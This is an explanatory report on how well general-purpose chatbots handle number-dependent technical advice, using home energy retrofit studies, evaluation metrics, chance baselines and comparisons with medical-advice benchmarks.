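# How reliable are general-purpose chatbots for technical advice that depends on numbers?

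## What are chatbots being asked to do, and how are their answers scored?

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a conversational product that runs on a large language model (LLM) and has no special training for the field a user asks about. An LLM learns probabilities from large amounts of text and uses them to write answers piece by piece. Much of the technical advice people ask these chatbots for depends on numbers, and a wrong number can cost money or do harm. People ask, for example, how much a new boiler will save, what a repair will cost, or how many milligrams of a drug a child can take.

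Home energy retrofits are a convenient test case. A retrofit measure is one change to an existing building that alters its energy use, such as adding attic insulation, and a package combines several measures. Most homeowners can't judge which measures suit their house, and an on-site assessment takes time and money, so asking a chatbot instead is tempting. Researchers have also checked chatbots' retrofit advice against simulations, audits and expert opinion, which is more checking than most everyday advice gets. They ran most of these tests on models from 2023 to early 2025. A score means little without the model's name and date, because those models are old by the standards of late 2026.

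### Three requests in one question

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot, "What should I do to cut my heating bill?" The chatbot could do three separate tasks in its answer, some much harder than others.

One job is to propose options. The list should include only options that could work in the house, and it shouldn't miss anything important. The order and amounts don't matter. Such a list is often enough for scoping, the early stage of a project when people identify what they might do and what they need to find out.

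To rank the options, an adviser has to know which measures save more or pay for themselves sooner, but not by exactly how much. Some errors cancel out, so an adviser who overstates every saving by 50% will still put the measures in the right order of payback. An error that affects only one measure can move it from the bottom of the list to the top. The adviser also needs a criterion for the ranking, since the cheapest measure, the one that cuts the most carbon dioxide and the one that pays back soonest may be three different measures.

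When a chatbot is asked for a number, its absolute size matters, and errors don't cancel as they can when options are compared. A household that borrows money on the strength of a predicted saving needs the predicted amount to be about right. Medicine has the same division of tasks: naming the drugs that doctors use for a condition, choosing among them for a particular patient, and giving the dose.

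Chatbots usually suggest measures, rank them and estimate their prices all at once, in a numbered list with a price range beside each item. The ranking and the prices need their own tests, because sensible suggestions don't show that either is correct. A reader who recognises five sensible measures may reasonably feel that the ranking and prices can be trusted too.

### How a model produces an answer

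The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples, from which it gradually learns how things in the data relate. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer, or answers to mathematical problems that a program can check. People use these models through larger products such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Many recent systems write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering, which has particularly improved their mathematics.

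At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the system then makes a weighted random choice among these tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the system should always choose the most likely token. Above zero, it sometimes chooses a less likely one, adds it to the text, and continues from there.

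A model puts nearly all of the probability on one token after the words "The capital of France is", but many prices are plausible after "A heat pump for this house will cost about", because real quotes vary with the house, the region and the year. The model might give one price a probability of 0.3, another 0.25 and a third 0.2 (these values are invented). Two people who ask the same question can then get different prices, both in fluent sentences, even when the model is working normally.

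Even temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of that batch affects the order of the additions. This shifts the probabilities very slightly, which can change which token the model chooses when two are almost tied. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 texts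 were identical.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) examined the token probabilities of four small models. These varied significantly between runs for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less for those near 0 or 1. So a model's answers should vary most where it has several plausible candidates, which is probably the case for many prices and savings.

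It is less clear how much this matters to someone seeking advice. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero and in almost every run at 0.7. But those figures count any change of wording, and two differently worded answers can recommend the same thing. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by only a few points between repeated runs. It varied most for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought. But *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* (2025), a Michigan State University study of six chatbots and models, found that repeating or slightly rewording a question could produce conflicting retrofit recommendations for the same house, and that earlier questions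 in a conversation could influence later answers. A single reply is therefore best treated as one of several the chatbot could have given.

### An invented house

This example uses a made-up house with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The house has a floor area of 150 m² and needs 6,000 kWh of heat a year. Electric resistance heaters supply that heat, turning each kWh of electricity into one kWh of heat. Electricity costs $0.15 per kWh, so the heating bill is $900 a year.

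The owner is considering two options. Air sealing and attic insulation would together cost $4,500 and cut the need for heat by a third, from 6,000 kWh to 4,000 kWh. A heat pump would cost $5,130. It moves heat from the outside air into the house and delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so it would supply the full 6,000 kWh of heat using 2,000 kWh of electricity.

| | Air sealing and attic insulation | Heat pump |
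|---|---|---|
| Cost | $4,500 | $5,130 |
| Electricity for heating, per year | 4,000 kWh | 2,000 kWh |
| Heating bill, per year | $600 | $300 |
| Saving, per year | $300 | $600 |
| Payback period | 15 years | 8.6 years |
| Discounted payback period, at 3% | 21 years | 11 years |

The payback period is the cost of a measure divided by the money it saves each year. For this house, it is 4,500 ÷ 300 = 15 years for the sealing and insulation and 5,130 ÷ 600 = 8.6 years for the heat pump. The sealing and insulation cost less but take longer to pay back, so ranking the two measures by purchase price gives the wrong order for payback.

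The discounted version counts later savings for less, because money in ten years' time is worth less than money now. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM*, define it as the smallest whole number of years n for which

S₁/(1 + d) + S₂/(1 + d)² + … + Sₙ/(1 + d)ⁿ ≥ I

where I is the cost, S is the saving in each year and d is the discount rate, which they set at 3%. At that rate the heat pump's first $600 counts as about $583 and its tenth as about $446. Ten years of savings add up to $5,118, which is $12 short of the cost, so the discounted payback is 11 years. The sealing and insulation take 21.

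The industry's *Standard Practice for Measuring Payback for Investments in Buildings and Building Systems* limits the payback calculation to costs and benefits up to the point when the investment has paid for itself. Leaving out later savings is a known limitation that puts long-lived measures such as insulation at a disadvantage.

Packages add a further complication, because the savings from each option can't simply be added together. Separately, the two options save $300 and $600 a year, and a careless adviser would promise $900, the whole heating bill. Together they save $700, because the insulated house still needs 4,000 kWh of heat, for which the heat pump uses 1,333 kWh of electricity at a cost of $200. The package costs $9,630 and pays back in 13.8 years.

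### Where the reference answers come from

Researchers score a chatbot against a reference answer, which they treat as correct and take from a simulation, an audit or experts. For retrofits, the simulation is often EnergyPlus. *Building Energy Modeling*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory), describes EnergyPlus as the US Department of Energy's open-source engine for simulating the energy use of whole buildings. The user describes a building's physical make-up and its heating, cooling and other equipment. The program then uses weather data to calculate the heat and moisture balance of each part of the building and how much energy the equipment consumes.

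Researchers test a measure by changing the description and running the program again. The saving is the difference between the two runs. Shu and colleagues, for example, represented new lighting by cutting lighting power to 47% of its original value, and air sealing by cutting the leakage area to 8%.

The houses come from ResStock, a model of the US housing stock that draws on surveys and census data and simulates homes in EnergyPlus. *ResStock 2024.2 Release* (White, Present and colleagues, 2024) documents a dataset of 550,000 modelled dwellings. Each represents about 252 real dwellings, and none corresponds to a specific real building. Its energy bills are based on state-average prices. Researchers can use the dataset to look up the energy use of a typical home before and after a retrofit without running simulations themselves.

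Homeowners would ask some questions that ResStock alone cannot answer. NLR's *Getting Started With ResStock* lists examples, including the cost of installing a heat pump and the savings at a specific address. Researchers therefore need cost data from elsewhere to calculate payback periods. The Michigan State team took unit prices from a separate national database and applied US averages to every home. Its reference answers for carbon dioxide are thus based on simulation, and those for payback also depend on these prices.

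That study also shows why it helps to keep the three requests apart. The models received descriptions of 16 retrofit packages with their costs, along with 28 facts about a house, and had to pick the package that would cut the most carbon dioxide and the one that would pay back soonest. They didn't have to come up with options or prices. They had to estimate the savings, but the study scored only their choices. It therefore tested ranking, and its results are weak evidence of how well the same models would draw up a list of options or price them.

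### What the scores measure

Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the chatbot's single choice is among the k best options in the reference answer. If the reference ranks four measures in the order A, B, C, D and the chatbot picks B, the choice counts as wrong for top-1 accuracy but right for top-3. If the chatbot picks the best measure for four out of ten houses and the second or third best for another three, its top-1 accuracy is 40% and its top-3 accuracy is 70%.

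Top-3 hit rate reverses the arrangement used in top-3 accuracy. The model gives three recommendations, and the score is the share of cases in which the single best option is among them. If A is the best option, a model that recommends B, D and A scores a hit, while one that recommends B, C and D scores a miss, even though two of its suggestions are nearly as good as A. Eight hits in ten houses give a rate of 80%. This is not comparable with 80% on top-3 accuracy, which gives credit for a near miss, whereas the hit rate gives the model three attempts at naming the best option. Shu and colleagues chose the hit rate because they built their system for early-stage use, where a homeowner wants a short list that contains the best measure and will also consider other factors in making the final choice.

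Lists of recommendations are usually scored on precision, the share of recommended items that are right, and recall, the share of right items that are recommended. If experts name ten suitable measures for a house and a chatbot suggests eight, six of which are on the experts' list, its precision is 6/8 = 75% and its recall is 6/10 = 60%. Either score alone is easy to inflate, so F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. A chatbot that suggests thirty measures, including all ten right ones, has perfect recall but a precision of 33%, and its F1 is 0.5.

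Kappa measures agreement between raters after subtracting what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a chatbot and an expert each label 100 measures as suitable or unsuitable, and they agree on 82. If each calls 50 of the measures suitable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. If each calls 90 suitable, chance alone would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so kappa is zero. Some studies also calculate kappa between two chatbots, but a high value doesn't show that either is right, because two models that make the same mistake every time agree perfectly.

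None of these measures shows whether a chatbot's numbers are accurate. To test that, a study has to compare each number directly with a reference value. A chatbot could price the example heat pump at $8,000, which is 56% too high, and still score full marks for recommending it.

### Why a score needs a baseline

The chance baseline is the score that random choice would get on the same test. For top-k accuracy with N equally likely options, it is k/N. The Michigan State study merged its 16 packages into ten categories, which gives baselines of 10% for top-1, 30% for top-3 and 50% for top-5. These are approximate because the categories did not all contain the same number of packages. A top-5 accuracy of 50% would therefore be no better than guessing, and the six models' average top-1 accuracy on payback, 11%, is hard to tell apart from guessing. Shu and colleagues used nine measures and three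 recommendations, for which the chance baseline is 3/9, or 33%.

The fixed-answer baseline is the score obtained by giving every case the same answer, and it is often much harder to beat than random guessing. If a heat pump is the best measure for 70 of 100 homes, attic insulation for 20 and new windows for 10, someone who answers "heat pump" every time scores 70% without reading any of the descriptions. A chatbot that reads each description and scores 65% does far better than random guessing among the three measures, which would score about 33%, but worse than the fixed answer.

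Real retrofit data are somewhat lopsided in this way. In Shu and colleagues' dataset, lighting replacement and solar panels together took about 67% of the top-three places for discounted payback. That figure isn't the score a fixed answer would get, but it suggests that a model could do well by recommending lighting and solar panels to everyone. The carbon dioxide test for the ResStock packages may have a similar problem, because many of the packages are nested. For example, one is a heat pump, a second adds insulation and air sealing, and a third adds electric appliances as well. The largest package will usually cut emissions more than the smaller ones inside it, whatever the house, so always choosing the largest is probably a strong fixed answer on that test.

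In the Michigan State study, some models recommended the same retrofit for all 400 homes on at least one of the two questions. A model's accuracy on such a question is just the share of homes for which that retrofit was marked correct, so it is no evidence that the model used the 28 facts about each house.

The same caution applies to listing tests. A standard leaflet of ten common measures, handed to every homeowner, would contain many of the items an expert would name for any given house. Evaluators need to compare a chatbot's recall with the leaflet's before crediting the chatbot with knowing something about the house in question.

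## How good are chatbots at listing the options?

Chatbots readily list sensible options, but their most common fault is suggesting too many. They also leave things out, especially when the user asks a vague question. For retrofits, the main evidence is an experiment on one house in Norway and a benchmark built from thousands of audits in New York. The most detailed evidence on omissions comes from cancer care.

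### Sixty answers about one house

In *Can ChatGPT AI Replace or Contribute to Experts' Diagnosis for Renovation Measures* (2025), Hidalgo-Betanzos, Prol-Godoy and colleagues asked the free version of ChatGPT how to retrofit a wooden terraced house in Oslo that was built in 1997 and has electric panel heaters.

The researchers used three prompts, each building on the one before. In the first, they gave ChatGPT roughly what an owner would know, such as the floor areas, the type of heating and a guess at the insulation thickness. They asked for passive measures, such as insulation and airtightness, at several levels of ambition, with reasons and references. In the second, they added U-values, which measure how quickly heat passes through a wall, roof or window. In the third, they named seven passive measures and asked ChatGPT to evaluate them by life-cycle cost, which counts what a measure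 costs and saves over its whole life. They ran each prompt ten times in July 2023 and ten times in December 2024, 60 runs in total.

| | Measures per answer, July 2023: average (range) | Measures per answer, December 2024: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt (owner's description) | 9.7 (6–17) | 10.5 (10–12) |
| Second prompt (U-values added) | 7.8 (6–10) | 12.2 (9–16) |
| Third prompt (seven measures named) | 8.2 (7–13) | 11.4 (7–17) |

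The paper's text gives the figure as 8.2, but the individual results average 9.0 over the nine runs that produced a list. In the tenth run, which the study recorded as not completed, ChatGPT asked for energy prices and the lifespan of each measure instead of answering. That was a reasonable reply for scoping, which includes working out what one still needs to know.

The ranges matter as much as the averages, because two owners who sent the same first prompt in July 2023 could have received lists of 6 and 17 measures. By December 2024, the lists had 10 to 12 measures. The newer version was much more consistent on this open question, but its answers to the other two prompts still varied widely.

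The number of measures listed doesn't measure recall, however, because a list of ten could include everything the house needs or only two of those things. Hidalgo-Betanzos and colleagues left a measure-by-measure comparison with expert advice to later work. Gonzalez Caceres, Karlshøj and colleagues (2022) give such advice for this house in *Evaluation of cost-effective measures for the renovation of existing dwellings*. They scanned the house with a laser, tested its outer shell and calibrated their calculations against its electricity use before recommending anything, whereas ChatGPT had only a one-paragraph description. The third prompt is an especially poor test of listing because it supplied seven of the answers. Two of the 2023 replies returned only those seven, and Google's Gemini, which the researchers tried once in November 2024, listed only five measures.

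Turning free text into countable items can introduce measurement errors. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), a program that searched models' answers for product names found one in only 75% of the answers about laptops, so a recognisable recommendation could count as a failure.

The answers changed most in their use of numbers. In July 2023, nine of the ten replies to the first prompt gave only general advice. In December 2024, all ten included some figures, and some replies to the third prompt calculated a payback period for each measure. The researchers did not validate these calculations, and the one they print as an example of high quality contains an obvious inconsistency. ChatGPT put the whole house's heating demand at 21,000 kWh a year and assumed that insulating the internal floor would save 12.5% of it, which gave a payback of 7.1 years. For the ground floor, it assumed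 the same area and percentage saving but applied the percentage to only 7,950 kWh, which gave a payback of 21.4 years. With the larger figure, it would have been 8.1 years. Both measures can still go on a list of options, but anyone who ranked them by these paybacks would put ground-floor insulation much too low.

The published grades do not support the abstract's claim that quality improved significantly between the two dates. On a five-step scale from low to high, the share of answers graded medium or better fell from 40% to 30% for the first prompt and from 100% to 30% for the second. For the third, the grades are identical run by run in both years. This looks like a copying mistake, because the answer printed as high quality appears among them as low to medium. The grades do not show that ChatGPT got worse either, because the researchers did the grading themselves and their scale gives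 credit for covering active measures, such as new heating equipment, although the prompts asked only for passive ones.

In 2023, replies to the first prompt cited an average of 4.6 sources, and some cited none until the researchers asked again. In 2024, the average rose to 8.3. Most sources were general guides or the websites of institutions and companies, and few gave results that would support a particular recommendation. The researchers checked only some of the references, all of which were real, and did not test whether each source supported the figure beside it.

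In the experiment, even the free ChatGPT of 2023 gave an ordinary owner a reasonable list of things to look into. The paper also rates ChatGPT above a conventional internet search for this purpose, but the experiment included no searches for comparison. Because it covered only one house, the experiment also can't show whether ChatGPT would have given a different list for another house.

### Eight models and 10,422 audits

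Unlike the Oslo experiment, *Retrieval over Reasoning* (Curcio, 2026) had a reference list for every building. New York's Local Law 87 requires owners of large buildings to commission energy audits and report the results to the city. The law calls for auditors to identify "all reasonable measures" that would cut a building's energy use or running costs, according to New York City's *Local Law 87 Annual Report FY 2017*. Curcio took 10,422 of these audits and treated the measures certified auditors had recommended as the correct answer.

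The measures fall into 19 categories, and a model has to choose which to recommend for each building. The right answer may include several. An earlier approach allowed only one category per building, and a conventional model got it right 25.9% of the time. That format made the task harder than it had to be, because a building that needs both new lighting and better boiler controls has no single right category.

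Curcio scored the lists with micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all buildings before calculating F1. If TP is the number of correct recommendations, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of missed ones, then

micro-F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose an auditor recommended four categories for a building and an LLM recommended twelve, including those four. The score for this building alone would be 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50. If the LLM recommended only eight, still including the auditor's four, the score would rise to 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67.

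Like the twelve-item adviser, the eight LLMs in the benchmark, from four providers, found most of what the auditors recommended (high recall) but also suggested many measures that the auditors did not (low precision). An auditor may have considered and dropped some of these extra measures, since New York auditors have tended to recommend measures that pay back in under five years (Building Energy Exchange, 2023).

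Chatbots probably recommend too many measures because they learned from general text. Guides to energy efficiency describe dozens of measures that suit some building somewhere, and a short description of a building rules out few of them. A model may have learned all of these measures without learning which ones auditors in New York usually recommend for a large apartment block from the 1930s.

### How retrieval shortens the list

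Retrieval supplies some of that local knowledge without changing the model, by finding relevant records and adding them to the prompt before the model answers. Curcio used a nearest-neighbour version, which looks for past cases similar to the new one and takes only fifteen lines of code.

The records contain many features that can be used to match buildings. NYC OpenData's *LL87 Energy Audit Data* (2021) has about 2,000 fields for audits from 2019 to 2024, including each building's systems and conservation measures. The example below shows how nearest-neighbour retrieval works in general, using three features and invented buildings.

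| | Year built | Floor area | Energy use per m² | Distance from new building | Auditor recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New building | 1930 | 9,000 m² | 250 kWh | – | not yet known |
| Building A | 1925 | 8,000 m² | 260 kWh | 0.35 | lighting, boiler controls, pipe insulation |
| Building B | 1980 | 9,500 m² | 240 kWh | 2.01 | lighting, cooling equipment |
| Building C | 1935 | 14,000 m² | 250 kWh | 1.02 | lighting, boiler controls |

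The program first puts the features on a common scale by dividing each difference by a typical spread for that feature (here 25 years, 5,000 m² and 50 kWh). Without this step, floor area would outweigh the other features, because a difference of 500 m² is a bigger number than a difference of 50 years, and Building B would look like the closest match. After scaling, Building A differs from the new building by 0.2 on each feature.

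Next, the program combines the differences into one distance by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. For Building A, the distance is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.35. The program then sorts the old buildings by distance and keeps the nearest few, in this case A and C.

Finally, the program copies the descriptions of A and C into the prompt, along with what their auditors recommended, and asks the LLM about the new building. The prompt then shows that auditors recommended lighting and boiler controls for both similar buildings and solar panels for neither. The LLM may still add recommendations based on the new building's description, but the examples favor leaving out much of the general list. In a fair test, the program must keep the new building's own audit out of the pool, or the prompt would contain the answer.

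Retrieval raised micro-F1 by between 0.11 and 0.20 for all eight models, mainly by improving precision. Curcio also tested each model with and without explicit reasoning (a chain of thought). Reasoning changed the score by between −0.018 and +0.010, which is no measurable difference, and cost up to 8.4 times as much. The models could probably reason well enough but lacked information that reasoning can't supply, such as what New York auditors tend to recommend.

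With retrieval, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.511. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Retrieval added between 0.11 and 0.20 to every model's score, so this one must have scored roughly 0.31 to 0.40 without it. Curcio describes 0.511 as comparable to a frontier model that costs about ten times as much to run. The open-weight model cost $0.00032 per building, or a little over $3 for all 10,422.

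A conventional model using gradient-boosted trees still did better than the LLMs, at 0.571. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model was trained on audit records, while the LLMs were given a few examples at most. Fine-tuning an LLM on such records is another way to give it local knowledge.

Neither score is high. A model would get a micro-F1 of 0.511 if about half of its recommendations were on the auditors' lists and it found about half of what the auditors recommended. Some of the gain from retrieval could come from learning which categories are common in New York, and a fixed list of the most common categories would achieve that part of the gain without using any information about the building. The audits cover large buildings, so the scores may not apply to a family house.

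### When a long list costs money

During scoping, missing a good measure does more harm than listing a useless one. An owner can read twelve suggestions in a minute or two, and a contractor can cross off the unsuitable ones during a visit, but a measure left off the list may never come up again. Accepting low precision in return for high recall therefore makes sense.

The balance shifts once each item leads to work. If only four of the twelve measures suit the house and a survey and quote cost $150 per measure, the owner spends $1,200 investigating the other eight. If the owner buys some of those anyway, the waste runs to thousands of dollars, and the savings may be smaller than promised because the measures overlap. New York City's report on Local Law 87 states that in city-owned buildings, reasonable capital improvements to the main systems "shall be completed" if the audit recommends them.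 An auditor who pasted a chatbot's list into an audit report could commit the city to paying for it.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and cooling, notes that having an engineer check the advice reduces the immediate risk. It also warns that evaluations rarely compare LLMs' retrofit advice with real energy savings or with what owners went on to do. Curcio's benchmark shows how far the models agree with auditors, but not whether the extra measures would have wasted money.

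Doctors face the same trade-off when they order tests. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) evaluated clinical LLMs in Brazilian Portuguese, using reference answers that contained an average of 6.6 medical tests per case. Three of the four models listed more than that. The Brazilian model Sabiá-4 listed the most, 19.1, and predictably had the highest recall. OpenAI's o3-mini listed only 5.6 and had the highest precision, but that was just 0.09, so even the shortest list consisted mostly of tests that were not in the reference.

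Chatbots can also rule out too few options. The 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) named 494,328 mental health interventions in 35,055 answers, about 14 per answer. They recommended 91.2% of these and advised against 8.8%. An answer about treatment should mostly recommend treatments, so that ratio doesn't prove that they recommended too many. But *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most of the LLMs it tested unnecessarily escalated care more often than physicians did.

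### What chatbots leave out

A list of options can be too long and still have gaps. The gaps are harder for a user to notice, because every item listed may be correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, measured such gaps directly, using the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. They broke each task into separate requirements, and an LLM judged whether a model's answer met each requirement, got it wrong or omitted it. The LLM judge agreed with clinicians on 80% of ratings, while the clinicians agreed with one another on 84%.

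During the work-up, doctors decide which examinations a patient needs, which is almost purely a listing task. Across 30 models, the answers omitted 33.4% of the required decisions at this stage and got only 0.3% wrong. The models often proposed the obvious scans and tissue tests but tended to leave out hepatitis B screening, checks of organ function before treatment, and baseline hearing and dental examinations. These steps protect the patient during treatment, but a short question about the cancer doesn't suggest them.

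Better models left out far fewer of the required work-up decisions. GPT-5.1 omitted 1.9% of them, compared with 27.7% for Baichuan-M2-32B, a smaller medical model. The average for all 30 models therefore understates how complete a leading chatbot's answer is likely to be, at least when the request is specific.

The wording of the request had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the same patient records with a broad request, a focused one and a detailed checklist. All 30 models made worse decisions with the broad request than with the focused one, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. Work-up suffered most. In one case, the answer to the broad request omitted a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, a search for distant tumours and routine blood tests. The same model included all of them when the request was focused, so it evidently had the information but did not apply it without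 a more specific request.

Checklists improved decisions in 28 of the 30 models, though only by a median of about 2 points. But they also made answers in 28 models stick less closely to the patient's record and contain more unsupported claims. One response to a checklist added useful checks on treatment side effects but also reported an inflamed oesophagus that nobody had confirmed.

For retrofits, there is less evidence on how the wording of a prompt affects the list. In the Oslo experiment, the 2023 lists were shorter when U-values were added, while the 2024 lists were longer. The prompt that added the U-values also repeated the original request, so the extra detail may not explain either change. EDRC's *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice*, a British research project, describes the effect of what people put in their prompts as under-examined.

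Users can also cause omissions by asking for too narrow a list. All three Oslo prompts asked for passive measures, which excludes heat pumps, although the house had electric panel heaters. In the invented house described earlier, which also had electric heating, the heat pump paid back much sooner than the sealing and insulation. An owner who asked only about insulation could get a complete and correct list that left out the better investment. In the December 2024 answer that the researchers printed as high quality, ChatGPT ignored the restriction and added a heat pump with solar panels at the end, which an owner would probably have wanted to know about.

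## Can chatbots pick the best measure for a particular house?

Chatbots from early 2025 could often name one of the better retrofit packages for cutting a home's carbon dioxide emissions. When asked which package would pay back soonest, they did about as well as random choice, and some did worse. Both results come from the Michigan State University study mentioned earlier, *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making*, which appeared in November 2025. *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (Shu and Zhao, 2025), a first version posted in September, covered seven models. Dropping one of them, ChatGPT o1, from the published version changed the averages by at most 2.2 percentage points.

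### Sixteen packages and 400 homes

The researchers drew 400 modelled homes from ResStock, spread evenly over 49 states and three housing types: single-family houses, multi-family buildings and mobile homes. Each combination has two or three homes, so a mobile home in Vermont counts as much as a detached house in Texas, and the averages don't describe US housing as a whole. (One of the 49 "states" is probably the District of Columbia, because NLR's *Public Datasets* lists Alaska and Hawaii as additions to a later release.) The homes had floor areas from 25 to 519 m², and the oldest were built before 1940.

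The models chose from 16 priced packages after reading 28 facts about each home, including its county, floor area, insulation, heating fuel, thermostat settings and number of occupants. The researchers chose facts that most households would know, so the prompt gave the county instead of the climate zone. They had GPT-4o rewrite the database entries from a household's point of view. The prompt also gave the models the role of a "house retrofit specialist".

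The packages are combinations of a few components. The numbers in this table are the study's package numbers.

| Heating equipment | Price of the equipment | Equipment alone | Plus air sealing and attic insulation | Plus sealing, insulation and electric appliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-source heat pump, three efficiency levels | $3,700 to $4,600, plus $143 per kW | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8 | 11, 12, 13 |
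| Air-source heat pump with the existing system as backup | $3,700, plus $143 per kW | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Geothermal heat pump | $870, plus $887 per kW | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| No new heating equipment | – | – | 16 | – |

Air sealing and attic insulation together added $8.40 to $41.98 per m². The appliances (a clothes dryer, an induction range and a heat-pump water heater) added about $4,700 to $5,000. Three of the heat pumps differed only in efficiency, so the researchers merged similar packages before scoring. This left ten categories, which match the filled cells in the table.

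For payback, the study used the simple version, without discounting.

### How the models scored

Each model made one choice per home for each goal.

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, average of six models | 39.9% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Carbon dioxide, best model | 54.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 92.8% (ChatGPT o3) |
| Carbon dioxide, worst model | 25.5% (Grok 3) | 53.8% (Grok 3) | 68.5% (DeepSeek R1) |
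| Payback, average of six models | 11.0% | 28.0% | 34.8% |
| Payback, best model | 14.3% (DeepSeek R1) | 44.0% (Gemini 2.0) | 52.5% (Gemini 2.0) |
| Payback, worst model | 6.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 15.0% (Grok 3) | 19.5% (Grok 3) |
| Random choice among 10 categories | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Random choice among 16 packages | 6% | 19% | 31% |

The last two rows were calculated for this report by applying the k/N formula from earlier to the ten categories and to the 16 packages. The study doesn't report a chance baseline or a fixed-answer baseline.

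Which of the two sets of figures is fairer depends on how the guesser chooses. Picking a category at random gives the first set. Picking one of the 16 packages at random gives a three-in-16 chance of landing in each merged air-source category and a one-in-16 chance of landing in each of the others. The top-5 score could then be anywhere from 31% to 69%, depending on which categories pay back soonest. The figures for 16 packages are therefore the lowest scores expected from random choice.

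The average top-1 accuracy on payback is close to guessing. The average top-5 accuracy is 34.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing among ten categories and only just above 31%, the lowest chance figure. Grok 3 scored only 19.5%. Over 400 homes, a guesser with a 31% chance of success would nearly always score within five points of 31%, so bad luck can't explain Grok 3's score. A score so far below chance suggests that the model was following a rule that was usually wrong.

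Gemini 2.0 had the lowest top-1 accuracy on payback but the highest top-3 accuracy. It picked the best category for only 26 of the 400 homes and the second- or third-best for 150. A model that chose the same category every time would produce this pattern if that category often ranked second or third but rarely first, so it's hard to say which of the six models was best at this task.

The carbon dioxide results are much better, and the average is higher than both chance rows at every level. But a chatbot could have scored above chance without working out anything about the individual home, as explained below.

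### Choosing the cheapest package

By varying the prompt, the researchers found that many of the wrong answers came from picking the measure with the lowest upfront cost. When asked for "the retrofit measure with the shortest payback period", most models picked that measure without accounting for the savings.

In the invented house from earlier, a chatbot following this rule would choose the sealing and insulation, although the heat pump pays back much sooner. The heat pump's price of $5,130 is realistic for this test because it matches the study's price list for the basic 10 kW model (3,700 + 143 × 10).

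The rule of choosing the cheapest package also excludes most of the options on this menu, whatever the house is like. A package that adds insulation to a heat pump always costs more than the same heat pump alone, so the cheapest package must be either sealing and insulation alone or a heat pump alone.

The rule can fail among heat pumps too. In *Heat pumps for all?*, Wilson, Munankarmi and colleagues (2024) concluded that high-efficiency cold-climate models avoid most of the bill increases that heat pumps might otherwise cause, but cost more to buy. So in some homes, the cheapest heat pump would raise the bill and never pay back, while a more expensive one would save money.

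Mentioning the savings in the prompt only partly helped. When the researchers added "considering both initial investment and energy cost savings", the models considered both in their reasoning, but their final recommendations often stayed the same. The paper doesn't report how often, or give separate accuracy scores for the two wordings.

The answers may have stayed the same because the prompt supplied the prices but not the savings, which the models had to estimate. Their written reasoning shows that they used assumed percentages. If a model applies the same saving to every package, say about 30% of the bill, the cheapest package will pay back soonest even if the arithmetic is correct. To get a different answer, the model needs a reasonable estimate of how much more one package saves than another in that particular house.

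The wording also affected how many options the models gave. When asked for the measure with "the greatest" carbon dioxide reduction and the one with "the shortest" payback, some models gave one option for each goal and others gave two or three. A homeowner could easily mistake the first option listed for the chatbot's top choice, even though the model hadn't ranked the options.

### Did the answers depend on the house?

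As noted earlier, some models gave all 400 homes the same answer on at least one question. On payback, Shu and Zhao report identical top-3 and top-5 scores (15.0% and 19.5%) for ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3, and the two models were right and wrong about exactly the same homes. The simplest explanation is that both gave the same single answer for every home.

The study's test of agreement between models is harder to interpret. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, and found negative values for the models' choices on both goals. They took this to mean that the models agreed less than chance would predict. This doesn't show that the choices were erratic, because models that are each perfectly consistent can also produce negative values.

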